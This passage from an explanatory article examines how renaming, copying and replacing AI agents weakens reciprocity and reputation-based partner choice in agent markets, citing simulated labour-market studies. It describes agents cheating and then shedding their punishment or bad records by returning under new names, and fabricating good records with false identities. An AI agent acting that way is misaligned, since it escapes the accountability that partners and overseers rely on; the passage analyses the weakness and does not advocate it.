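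Agents can form lasting ties when the setting gives them a reason to. In Diagon, the simulated labour market, Liu and colleagues found that the share of pairs in which each agent hired the other rose far above chance. Agents with better payment histories also tended to end up richer. But those agents needed each other's skills, and their payment histories came from actual jobs. Moltbook's agents had no such need, and anyone can invent a history on ERC-8004.

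### What identity reset damages most

Mutualism works just as well when agents change their names, because the helper benefits whoever the partner is. Renaming also has little effect on agents that leave bad partners without consulting a record, because they already treat each new partner as a stranger.

The effect on direct reciprocity depends on what the partners know about each other. Two retailers with a contract know who the other is, so renaming an agent doesn't release either of them from the consequences of a sloppy report. Where agents know each other only by name, a cheat can end its punishment by returning under a new name, and w(1 − q) ≥ c/b may no longer hold because too many defections go unanswered.

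Copying, renaming and replacing agents most weakens partner choice based on records and indirect reciprocity, which relies on the same records. An agent can shed a bad record by changing its name, so only good records remain to guide a choice, and false identities can create those for less than a cent. Observers made records work well among Leung, Turrini and colleagues' learning agents, but those observers remembered what they had actually seen, and the players could not change their names. In an open market without either safeguard, an agent that trusts the records may do worse than one that ignores them.
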